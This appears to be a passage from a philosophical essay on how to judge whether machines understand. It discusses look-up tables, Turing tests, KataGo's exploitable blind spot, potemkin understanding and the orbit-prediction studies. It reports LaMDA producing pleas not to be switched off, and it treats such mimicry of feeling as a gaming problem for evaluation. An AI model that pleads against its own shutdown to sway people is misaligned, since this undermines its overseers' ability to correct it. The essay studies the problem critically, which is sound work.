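2. A large and clever team with enough time could list all the sequences in which one party's replies are sensible.
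3. The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the sequences that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It then does the same with everything typed so far, and so on.
4. So the machine can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types.
5. But it only retrieves what the team wrote, and so has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

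Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, and the argument works equally well for understanding. If the machine makes a good pun, somebody on the team thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. His brilliant moves are no evidence that he understands chess.

Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) asks whether intelligence is like a cold or like fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold to get out of school, because he can imitate the symptoms without having the germ. But it would be silly to say that someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour was only faking fluency. Block's machine is a problem for the comparison with fluency, since it could chat for an hour and all the fluency would belong to the team that built it. Block therefore has a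 good case against defining understanding as the ability to converse. Whether he also has a case against treating conversation as evidence of understanding depends on how likely it is that such a machine is doing the talking.

### How large the table would be

Block considered the objection that his list would be impossibly long. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's test contains 100 sentences, the number of sequences is (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A smaller machine could store just one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then vary independently, but that would still leave about 10⁷⁵⁰ sequences.

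Shieber asked how long a test the largest possible machine could pass. He assumed that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, and that people speak 200 words a minute. That makes about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of likely conversations lasting *t* seconds is roughly

2^(16.7*t*)

Each extra second multiplies the number by about 100,000. The table compares that number with how many conversations various machines could store, generously assuming each takes only one bit. The storage limits come from Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014).

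| Length of test | Conversations | Machine that could store them |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 10²⁸ | A sphere one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre |
| 27 seconds | 10¹³⁶ | The largest sphere whose signals could cross it in time to reply |
| 36.6 seconds | 10¹⁸⁴ | The whole universe, with a bit in every smallest meaningful volume |
| 1 minute | 10³⁰¹ | None |
| 1 hour | 10¹⁸⁰⁶² | None |

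The machine with a one-mile radius could pass a test of about nineteen words. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, far more than Shieber estimates, the test could extend only to about 800 words, which he notes is far less than a five-minute conversation.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He added that it might be physically possible if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible. Shieber rejects that possibility because, under current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter can be divided.

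Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, points out that Turing offered a criterion rather than a definition. A logically possible counterexample would count against a definition of understanding, which has to hold in every possible case, but Turing needed his criterion to hold only in the actual world. Copeland also traces the look-up objection to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956.

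A likelihood ratio shows how much a merely possible cheat matters. Suppose a system that understands passes a long test with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't passes by luck with probability 0.001. Now suppose that some systems without understanding contain a cheat that always passes, and let *q* be the probability that such a system contains it. The ratio is then

0.9 / (*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*))

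With no cheats, the ratio is 900. It falls to 899 if *q* is one in a million, to about 9 if *q* is 0.1, and to 1.8 if *q* is 0.5. A possible cheat therefore weakens the evidence only to the extent that it is probable. For a look-up machine larger than the universe, *q* is effectively zero, so being able to imagine one barely weakens the evidence.

A smaller machine might store answers to only some of the things a judge could say. Random questioning is a good defence against this. Shieber shows that if a system can respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen conversations is less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

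Only the person who chose the conversations can be sure of this result, because someone who reads the transcripts can't rule out that the questioner kept to topics the machine was known to handle well. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". An achievement that a company selects and announces raises the same doubt, which is one reason Andrew Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

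Block also suggested a more practical cheat. Nobody converses perfectly, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a small store of conversations and "a bag of tricks". He had in mind the tricks of a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone mentioned her father, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. The program was only about two hundred lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. For a sceptic who wants a realistically probable cheat, something like this is a better candidate than a table of everything.

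### The gaming problem

Robert French, one of BACON's critics, thought no collection of tricks would be enough. In *The Chinese Room*, French (2000) rejects Searle's story because he thinks nobody could write the rule book. He would ask the room how well the name "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear or a glamorous film star. He would also ask whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like pins and needles in the foot or like cold water on the head. People find these questions easy because they have spent their lives hearing words and living in bodies. French argued that a machine without such a life could never match their answers.

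French seems to have underestimated how much of that life people write down. A model that has learned from millions of names and stories may well judge that the name Flugly suits the bear, though it has never held one. This helps language models answer French's questions but makes their answers harder to interpret.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this difficulty the gaming problem in a 2023 article carried by York University's YFile. Their concern is sentience, the capacity to have feelings. They define gaming as what happens when a system without feelings uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it has them. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. Their example is LaMDA, a Google language model that produced pleas not to be switched off. When a person expresses such a fear, it is evidence of feeling. But LaMDA was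 trained on text in which people often express fears, and which even includes discussions of what an AI would have to do to convince people that it has feelings. David Chalmers adds, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), that it is not very hard to get language models to report that they are not sentient.

The records that models learn from also contain the outward signs of creativity and conscience. Poets explain why they crossed out a line, scientists write memoirs about the moment they saw the answer, and officials write letters resigning on principle. A model trained on such records will tend to produce similar explanations and letters whether or not it has the creativity or conscience that usually lies behind them.

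A more impressive performance isn't necessarily better evidence of understanding. Quality is evidence of understanding only if it is harder to achieve without understanding, and a model that has learned from many noble letters of resignation may write a noble one about as easily as a clumsy one. In that case, *q* in the formula above is no longer negligible.

Animals raise this problem far less, if at all. Birch told IEEE Spectrum, in *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, that someone studying a mouse doesn't have to worry about whether it knows everything that humans find persuasive. Chandaria and colleagues similarly point out that nobody supposes an animal in pain learned to behave that way by imitating other creatures in pain, whereas a language model did learn to talk about pain by imitation.

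Andrews and Birch conclude that when gaming occurs, the behaviour can no longer be interpreted as evidence. This follows from their definition of gaming, which covers only systems without feelings. But an observer doesn't know in advance whether a system has the capacity in question, and learning a sign by imitation doesn't show that the capacity is missing. A child who learned to say sorry by copying her parents may also be sorry. Imitation weakens the evidence by bringing the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

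The problem is also milder for understanding than for feeling. An actor can describe a toothache convincingly without having one. It is much harder to keep answering new questions about pulleys correctly without keeping track of how pulleys work, because the answers have to be right and not just sound like an engineer's. If the questions are varied enough, understanding the subject may be the easiest way to imitate someone who does.

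One way to reduce gaming is to keep the relevant material out of the training data. The philosopher Susan Schneider would give her test for consciousness only to systems that had no access to information about consciousness. Chalmers agrees that evidence from a model trained on such material is much weaker, but asks whether anyone could build a language model without it. Keeling and colleagues add that a model trained without any language about consciousness would presumably not understand the test.

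Tests of scientific understanding can largely avoid this problem. Researchers can withhold one result from the training data and leave in the rest of the subject, as Hassabis proposed with general relativity. If the result is new to everyone, as the proofs of the Erdős problems were, they don't have to withhold it, although a model can still reproduce the tricks such proofs use.

If a model solved quantum gravity and told the story of how it chose and solved the problem, the theory would be harder to fake than the story. Libraries are full of scientists' stories about how they chose their problems, but no book contains a correct theory of quantum gravity. Yet when Altman asked Deutsch about such a case, Deutsch cared most about the model's story.

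### A hole in superhuman Go

Top performance can mislead even when the machine had nobody to imitate. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo was looking far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Yet human amateurs easily beat the second program.

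In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attack uses this rule:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo could still save the ring, but it plays elsewhere, as if the ring were safe.
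5. The attacker fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo program.

KataGo beat professionals without grasping, at least for rings, that a surrounded group can be captured, which beginners learn in their first lesson. Its many wins would not have revealed this to an observer, because large rings seldom occur in ordinary games. Shieber's calculation works because the conversations are a random sample of all possible ones, whereas ordinary games of Go sample only ordinary positions. KataGo's record is therefore good evidence that it will go on winning ordinary games, but much weaker evidence that it grasps capture in general.

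The weakness has been hard to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had already trained a version on ring positions, and an attacker beat it in 91% of games. Another version went through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and still lost 81%. A program built on a different kind of neural network lost 78%. Most of the reliable attacks were new variations on the ring. If the retrained programs had learned that a ring is a group like any other, a new variation should not have beaten them so often.

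People have blind spots too. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, missed that the program Deep Fritz was threatening checkmate on its next move, and nobody concluded that he didn't understand checkmate. The comparison is also a little unfair to KataGo, because its attacker practised on a frozen copy that couldn't learn from its losses. Nobody can stop a grandmaster from learning while searching for his weaknesses over millions of games, so people might have more blind spots than they think.

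But Kramnik would have seen the threat at once if somebody had pointed to it, and no opponent could have made him repeat the mistake in nine games out of ten. His mistake was a lapse in applying something he knew. KataGo repeats its mistake whenever an opponent builds the right position, and training meant to remove the mistake has only partly worked, which suggests something is missing from what the program learned. KataGo may still understand a lot about Go, since it handles an enormous range of positions that nobody has played before. A person who understood engines in general but was always wrong about one rare type would still understand a great deal about engines.

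## The objection that achievements ask too much

Most people would lose to KataGo, and very few could prove an open conjecture or design an antenna for a satellite. Nobody concludes that they understand nothing. Achievements may therefore be poor markers for a reason unrelated to gaming, which is that most beings that understand could never produce them. Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. Most people never patent an invention, make a scientific discovery or win a major prize.
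2. They still understand a great deal, and children and many animals understand some things.
3. A test that most beings with understanding would fail is a bad test of understanding.
4. So patents, discoveries and prizes are bad tests of understanding.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is ambiguous, because a test that cannot show that understanding is absent can still be a good way to show that it is present.

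### Patents and water tubes

Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patent records to tax records to find out who becomes an inventor. About 8 in 1,000 people born in the early 1980s to parents in the richest 1% had been named on a patent or patent application by around age 30, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those from the poorer half of families. More will have been named since, but patents are clearly rare in both groups. Test scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between rich and poor, so patenting seems to depend heavily on upbringing and opportunity as well as ability.

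Patents also undercount inventions, because only a small fraction of patentable inventions receive one (de Rassenfosse, *What Proportion of Knowledge is Patented?*, 2025). When Eric von Hippel and colleagues surveyed British adults, about 6% had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years. That is far more than patent records would suggest, but about 94% had not, and presumably most of them understood everyday products such as kettles and bicycles.

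A four-year-old who stops her brother from pulling out the bottom brick of a tower knows what else will move if he does, so she understands in the working sense. New Caledonian crows may have a little of this understanding too. In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues gave them tubes of water with food floating out of reach. The crows raised the water by dropping in objects that sank rather than ones that floated, and they chose a tube of water over a tube of sand. They didn't learn to prefer a narrow tube, in which each object raises the water further, so they seem to have grasped only part of what the water level depends on. A test that only an inventor could pass would detect neither the child's understanding nor the crows'. Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 avoids the problem by letting a referee veto challenges that would be unrealistic for an average person.

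### Milgram's volunteers

Many people also fail to keep to a value when it requires a sacrifice. In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported an experiment in which a man in a laboratory coat told 40 volunteers to give another person a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The other person was an accomplice and received no shocks. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the highest switch, at 450 volts. Many of the volunteers sweated and trembled. Their distress is hard to explain unless they understood that hurting somebody is wrong.

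Researchers still disagree about how to interpret Milgram's result. In a questionnaire he sent afterwards, only 56% of participants across his experiments said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his unpublished records in 2020 and found that people who believed in the shocks were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that many of those who continued were helping with what they thought was important science, rather than simply obeying. They may therefore have put one value above another.

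The set-up also affected how many people refused. When Milgram had volunteers press the victim's hand onto a metal plate, only 12 of 40 went to the highest voltage. That means 70% refused, compared with 35% in the original version, so refusal was too demanding as a marker in the original but not in the version with the plate. Anyone who tests a machine's values under pressure should find out how people behave under the same pressure. If a machine gives in where most people would, we can learn very little from its failure about whether it understands the value.

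### Minsky on ordinary thought

In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1982) thought sceptics were wrong to start from exceptional achievements. They could not explain how Beethoven and Einstein did their work, and concluded that no machine could do it. But people can't explain how they get their everyday ideas either, so Minsky wanted sceptics to realise that their arguments "imply that ordinary people can't think, either".

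Minsky claimed that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. A composer has to master phrases and themes, but so, to some extent, does everyone who talks coherently. Larger musical forms require skills that good storytellers also have in some degree. On this view, a genius has an unusual combination of common abilities, along with intense interest and enough confidence to ignore other people's scorn. Minsky suspected that genius might begin by accident in childhood. Most children who spoon sand into a pail care about filling the pail, but one might become interested in how she is getting better at filling it, and so start learning how to learn.

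Minsky also answered people who think, as Deutsch and Hassabis nearly do, that choosing a problem is the hardest part. He argued that solving any hard problem means breaking it into problems one can solve, so inventing problems is already part of ordinary intelligence. A woman who has locked herself out does this when she asks who has a spare key and whether the kitchen window is open. His argument is a good reply to the claim that machines can't pose problems at all, but it does less to show that they can pose one worth years of other people's time.

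If Minsky is right about genius, ordinary competence is the better place to look for understanding. Most people have it, so its absence would be informative. But a machine can manage ordinary tasks with tricks too, as he showed with STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in the 1960s to solve problems such as this one:

- Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father.
- In two years, Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill.
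- Their three ages add up to 92.

Bill is 8, his father is 28 and his father's uncle is 56. STUDENT used the assumption that "is" usually means "equals". It did not determine what a father's uncle was, and only detected that the phrase resembled "Bill's father".

Minsky didn't think the program's use of tricks settled whether it understood, because he suspected that meanings in people are also bags of tricks. Unlike the program, a person has many tricks for each idea and can switch between them. Someone can recognise three things by counting aloud or by matching them one to one with another three, and if one method fails she tries the other. He thought that neither a machine nor a child with only one way of dealing with numbers would understand them.

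Minsky offered little evidence for his account of genius, and machines have since developed in an order it doesn't predict. Some have solved research-level mathematics problems and still made mistakes with decimals, which is odd if brilliance is common sense with something added. Perhaps his account holds for people but not for these machines.

### Flattering pictures of people

Some standards are too high because they rest on an exaggerated idea of what ordinary people do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this error "anthropofabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). It combines two mistakes: defining a mental capacity by human performance and overestimating that performance.

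His main example is whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have some success in taking account of what a rival can see, but they largely fail at tasks that involve cooperating. Some researchers count the successes as a limited theory of mind. Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics say that a genuine theory of mind must work across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people do without this ability in most of their everyday dealings with each other. So the sceptics would be denying chimpanzees a theory of mind for lacking something that people rarely use.

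Buckner marks typical human performance with "+" and the highest human performance with "++". He allows that there may be good reasons to define a term at the "+" level, but says that a definition at the "++" level needs a much better defence than it usually gets. A Nobel-worthy discovery is clearly at the "++" level. It would be anthropofabulation to say that only beings capable of such discoveries "really" understand, but not to ask a machine for one as evidence that it understands.

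As a remedy, Buckner recommends a principle from David Hume, who complained in 1739 that philosophers' theories of thought were too refined to fit animals, or even "children and the common people". Buckner takes this to mean that researchers should be equally sceptical about humans and animals, including when they run tests. Many experiments have instead compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans, or children who had a parent nearby with apes who did not.

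Buckner's idea applies to language models too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine a machine's performance closely but rarely ask how the human performance they compare it with was chosen and scored. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that in grammar tests, this could mean expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model while excusing people's errors as slips.

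Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two related biases. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. One team found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in long, nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

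The other bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's method because it differs from the way people do things. A machine that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no child was ever taught that procedure, whereas a machine with a huge table of memorised sums cannot. They distinguish this bias from anthropofabulation, which concerns how well a system performs rather than how it works, though both can lead to standards that no machine could meet.

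The first bias especially affects invention as a test of understanding. A model used to answer questions about tax returns has no workshop or budget, and nobody asks it to invent anything. A person in that position would probably not invent anything either.

### When failure counts against a machine

The main reply to the objection is that sceptics offer achievements as sufficient for understanding, not as necessary. Altman asked Deutsch whether solving quantum gravity would be enough, not whether anything less would do. Turing admitted that machines might think very differently from people and so do badly at his imitation game, but he said this need not trouble anyone if a machine did well. On this reading, step 3 is false, and failing such a test is only weak evidence that a machine doesn't understand, as the arithmetic for inventions showed.

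The reply works only for people who treat an achievement as sufficient evidence of understanding, not as a requirement. Jefferson made it a requirement when he said he would not agree that machine equals brain *until* a machine wrote a sonnet. It is also easy to slide from the first claim to the second in conversation. Somebody who begins by saying that a great discovery would convince him may end by saying that a machine can't understand chemistry because it has never discovered anything, though most chemistry teachers haven't discovered anything either.

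Mistaking weak evidence for evidence of absence matters most in judgements about moral status, because a mistake there can hurt someone. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they feared the drugs were dangerous and partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as older children do. The babies could not describe their pain, and some doctors took the weak evidence of it as evidence that they felt none. Requiring achievements would be even worse than requiring a description of pain. Babies, most adults and every dog would fail, and their capacity to suffer doesn't depend on what they can invent. A machine should not lose moral consideration because it has discovered nothing, and a brilliant discovery would not earn it any unless discovery is evidence of consciousness.

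*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against errors in both directions. It cites the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial", the refusal to see capacities that other creatures share with people. It also mentions models that could not answer in the required format when given a false-belief test, which asks, for example, where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was out. Such a model may still assign a higher probability to the right ending of the story, which anyone who looked only at its answers would miss.

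### Moving goalposts

Defenders of machines often complain that sceptics raise the standard as soon as a machine meets it. In a much-discussed case in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego ran a version of the Turing test. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. In 1950 Turing had predicted only that, in about fifty years, an average judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes.

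A common reaction was that the test only measures how easily machines can fool people. The experiment gives good reasons for this objection, even if it looks like moving the goalposts. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Without these instructions, judges chose it as the human only 36% of the time, although the model knew just as much. They also chose ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, slightly more often than GPT-4o, by 23% to 21%. GPT-4o can answer countless questions about what would happen if something changed, while ELIZA can answer none, so a test that ranks them about equal doesn't measure understanding very well. Jones and Bergen called it a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence.

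Some critics had also doubted the test long before any machine passed it. Block published his look-up machine in 1981, and Bringsjord and his colleagues complained about trickery in 2001. They didn't have to move anything in 2025. Someone who had pointed to machines' failures at the Turing test as proof that they didn't understand is in a weaker position. By the rules of probability,

P(U) = P(E) × P(U | E) + P(not E) × P(U | not E)

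so a person's present opinion has to be a weighted average of what she would think after a success and after a failure. Suppose she gives understanding a probability of 0.2 and success a probability of 0.1. If a failure would lower her to 0.18, a success has to raise her to 0.38. She can't count failures against the machine and then say that success would have meant nothing.

If she has strong independent reasons to think the machine doesn't understand, she may still take its success as evidence that the test is easier to pass without understanding than she had supposed. Hofstadter reasoned like this about Chopin. This reasoning becomes a problem when somebody applies it to every test in turn. Five independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability of understanding from 0.01 to about 0.71. Real successes are not independent, because the same training may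 explain all of them, so the true figure would be lower. But a sceptic whose opinion has not changed at all after chess, the Turing test, the olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis ought to explain why.

A sceptic who revises a test for a good reason can usually say how a machine could pass it without understanding, and what such a machine would get wrong. In 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. He suspected that Hans was watching the questioner for small movements. If so, the horse should fail when the questioner didn't know the answer, and it did. Pfungst's revision was fair, even though he had rejected a test that the horse kept passing. Someone who revises a test to avoid its conclusion typically makes no such prediction and doesn't promise to accept the result of a new test.

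Mitchell's view that mathematical olympiad medals show reckoning and not judgment relies on a distinction that Smith published in 2019, years before a machine reached gold-medal level, so the distinction was not invented to dismiss the medals. Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are less clear. Mathematicians who read the proof and find that it needed no deep new idea will have learned something about the problem, and they should think a little less of any human who might have proved it in the same way. Someone who decided that the hypothesis must have been easy as soon as he heard that Claude had helped to prove it has no such evidence.

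### Different standards for people and machines

Even a fair-minded sceptic may want more from a machine than from a person, and the best defence of this starts from the fact that tests of people take some knowledge for granted. A driving examiner checks that a learner can park and stop at crossings, but not that she knows a pedestrian who walks behind a van is still there, because practically every adult knows this. Millière and Rathkopf argue more generally that psychological tests rely on many assumptions about how people typically operate, and that there is no reason to assume in advance that these hold for language models.

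When a person achieves something, we already know a good deal about the kind of mind they have. A student who writes a correct proof in an examination hall almost certainly understands much of it, since people have few other ways to produce one and the invigilator is watching for those. A machine may have more of these other ways, so somebody has to show that the link between proof and understanding holds for it as well. This is compatible with Buckner's equal scepticism, because the sceptic asks how else the student or the machine could have produced the proof, even though the answer is different for each.

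An extra demand is defensible only if a machine could meet it. A definition of understanding should not assume the conclusion, for example by saying that only living brains can understand. Millière and Rathkopf object that such definitions turn a research question into one that no evidence could answer.

The same reasoning also weakens the evidence from machines' failures. A ten-year-old who can't say how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry" probably has trouble with counting or spelling. A language model may make the same mistake because it receives text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. A sceptic who discounts a machine's proofs because it works so differently from a student must accept that its silly mistakes may also be weaker evidence than a student's, and so can't treat every one as decisive.

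## Questioning the machine and examining how it works

A machine can arrive at a proof in more ways than a student can, so an examiner has more to rule out before treating its proof as evidence of understanding. Keeping the answer out of the training data rules out copying, and a full record of the attempts shows how much luck or human selection contributed. But a machine that passes both checks may still be unable to do anything with its proof beyond producing it. The examiner can learn more by questioning the machine, setting it new problems or looking inside it.

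### Explaining and teaching

Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, imagines two people who pass the bar exam, one by studying law and the other by memorising the answers. Their exam papers could be identical, but a client with an unusual lease would soon be able to tell them apart. Good answers to further questions make memorisation a less likely explanation, and Turing's oral examination works the same way.

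Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, adapt this idea to science. They start from a theory by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, on which scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Someone who understands gases in this way knows that a sealed can may burst in a fire, and doesn't need to work out the pressure. Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a machine has gained scientific understanding:

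1. It can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation, and use them in a new context.
2. It can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

The first condition rules out an oracle, a system that gives correct predictions and nothing else. Krenn and colleagues count AlphaFold as one. The condition is hard to check, though, because a computer can do an exact calculation in a fraction of a second and then report the result in rough terms.

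The second condition is too weak by itself, since a good textbook can help thousands of readers understand a subject without understanding anything itself. Krenn and colleagues propose a test that partly deals with this problem. A teacher, who may be a machine or a human scientist, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding. A textbook would fail because it can't answer the referee's questions.

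The explanations have to be non-trivial, or an equally confused teacher and student would pass. Krenn and colleagues admit that some results would be inconclusive, and they leave aside whether the theory being taught is true. They also believe that a machine that understands something can always explain it to people, however far ahead of them it is. This is hard to accept, because some excellent mathematicians teach badly, and people might be as unable to follow the machine's explanation as a dog is to learn calculus. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence about whether a machine understands than passing it.

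In 2022, before any of the proofs discussed above, researchers asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them understand something new. None of the scientists described a machine that had gained the understanding itself.

### Four tests and "what if" questions

An examiner can also ask for more than explanations. In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson say that understanding a thing means having a model of its causes and other relations, and they propose four tests of whether a system has one. Their example is a circuit that adds three binary digits. It consists of simple gates, such as an AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on, and its delays make timing matter.

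| Test | Example | How a system might pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An AND gate's output is on. What were its inputs? | Store every combination |
| Achieving a goal | Switch on one output before a deadline without ever switching on a forbidden point | Try things until something works |
| Explanation | One input was on all along and the other has just come on. Why did the output come on? | Repeat a textbook |
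| Re-creation | Build an OR gate from an AND gate and three NOT gates | Recall a published diagram |

The last column is not theirs, but they say that a system without understanding could pass some of the tests, though they think it is unlikely to pass all four. This is reasonable if each kind of cheating works on only one test. But someone who had memorised a thorough textbook might pass the prediction, explanation and re-creation tests on a standard circuit, so passing all three would be little more evidence of understanding than passing one. An examiner can avoid this by wiring up a circuit that nobody has built before, with delays chosen at random.

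Bieger and Thórisson also suggest testing the limits of what a system knows by introducing an unfamiliar change, such as asking a tennis player how she would play in microgravity. In 2024 Kristian Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and de Regt proposed a benchmark for people and machines in which such questions are central. Its three levels of questions, from easiest to hardest, call for information, an explanation, and an account of what would be different if circumstances were different. Questions about tides, for example, might be when high tide occurs, why there are usually two a day, and what would happen if the Moon were farther away.

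This proposal is very close to the working definition of understanding used here. It is a plan for a benchmark rather than a set of results. Any benchmark becomes less useful once its questions are in the training data. A language model has probably read that doubling the Moon's distance would cut the tides it raises to an eighth of their present height. It is less likely to have read that at 1.7 times the distance they would be about a fifth as high. A model that gets only the first question right has probably memorised the answer.

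### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Roitblat gives an example of how a small change to a question can expose a memorised answer. He asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more. The familiar riddle compares a pound of each. He found thousands of web pages with that version but only one with his, and that page was posted after the model was trained. ChatGPT answered that the two weigh the same, even though it correctly stated in the same answer that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds.

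Mancoridis and colleagues studied failures of this kind systematically. They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who has understood a concept would answer all of them correctly. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define haikus wrongly and write them wrongly too, so when a person gives a correct definition, it is good evidence that she can recognise a haiku. If a language model answers the keystone correctly but still misapplies the concept, they say it has potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

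Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had correctly defined. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised the mistake.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
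|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers set the first rate at double the share of wrong answers so that a rate of 1 would mean no better than guessing, which would get half of those questions right.

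One objection is that a definition is a poor keystone even for people. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one. Mancoridis and colleagues responded by also requiring correct answers to some of the classification questions before a model passed the keystone. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on the later questions. Another objection is that people might find the tasks hard too. Mancoridis and colleagues replied with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but testing a group of people on the same tasks would have been more convincing. Some failures may also have little to do with the concept. A language model may fail at rhyme, for example, because rhyme depends on sound and the model works with written text.

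The study also tested whether models were consistent. A model produced an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and later judged it in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. So even in 2025, not all language models were this inconsistent. But o3-mini did much worse on another test, in which it wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. About a third of its grades differed from those it should have given if it had understood the concept throughout.

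These results justify asking a machine both to state its ideas and to use them. They are weaker evidence about current models, which are much more capable than the ones in the study.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A system can also fail to transfer what it has learned when it has made no mistakes at all on its original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. Kepler could predict orbits too, but Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force between a planet and its star:

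F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, the team gave it the new task of predicting the force on a planet. They trained it a little further on the true force at 1% of the positions in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining positions were poor.

They then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance. A very simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible for a system that extrapolated from the right quantities.

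In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models had certainly read Newton's law. The instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that the law applied. Reciting the law without noticing when to use it is much like what GPT-4o did with its rhyme scheme.

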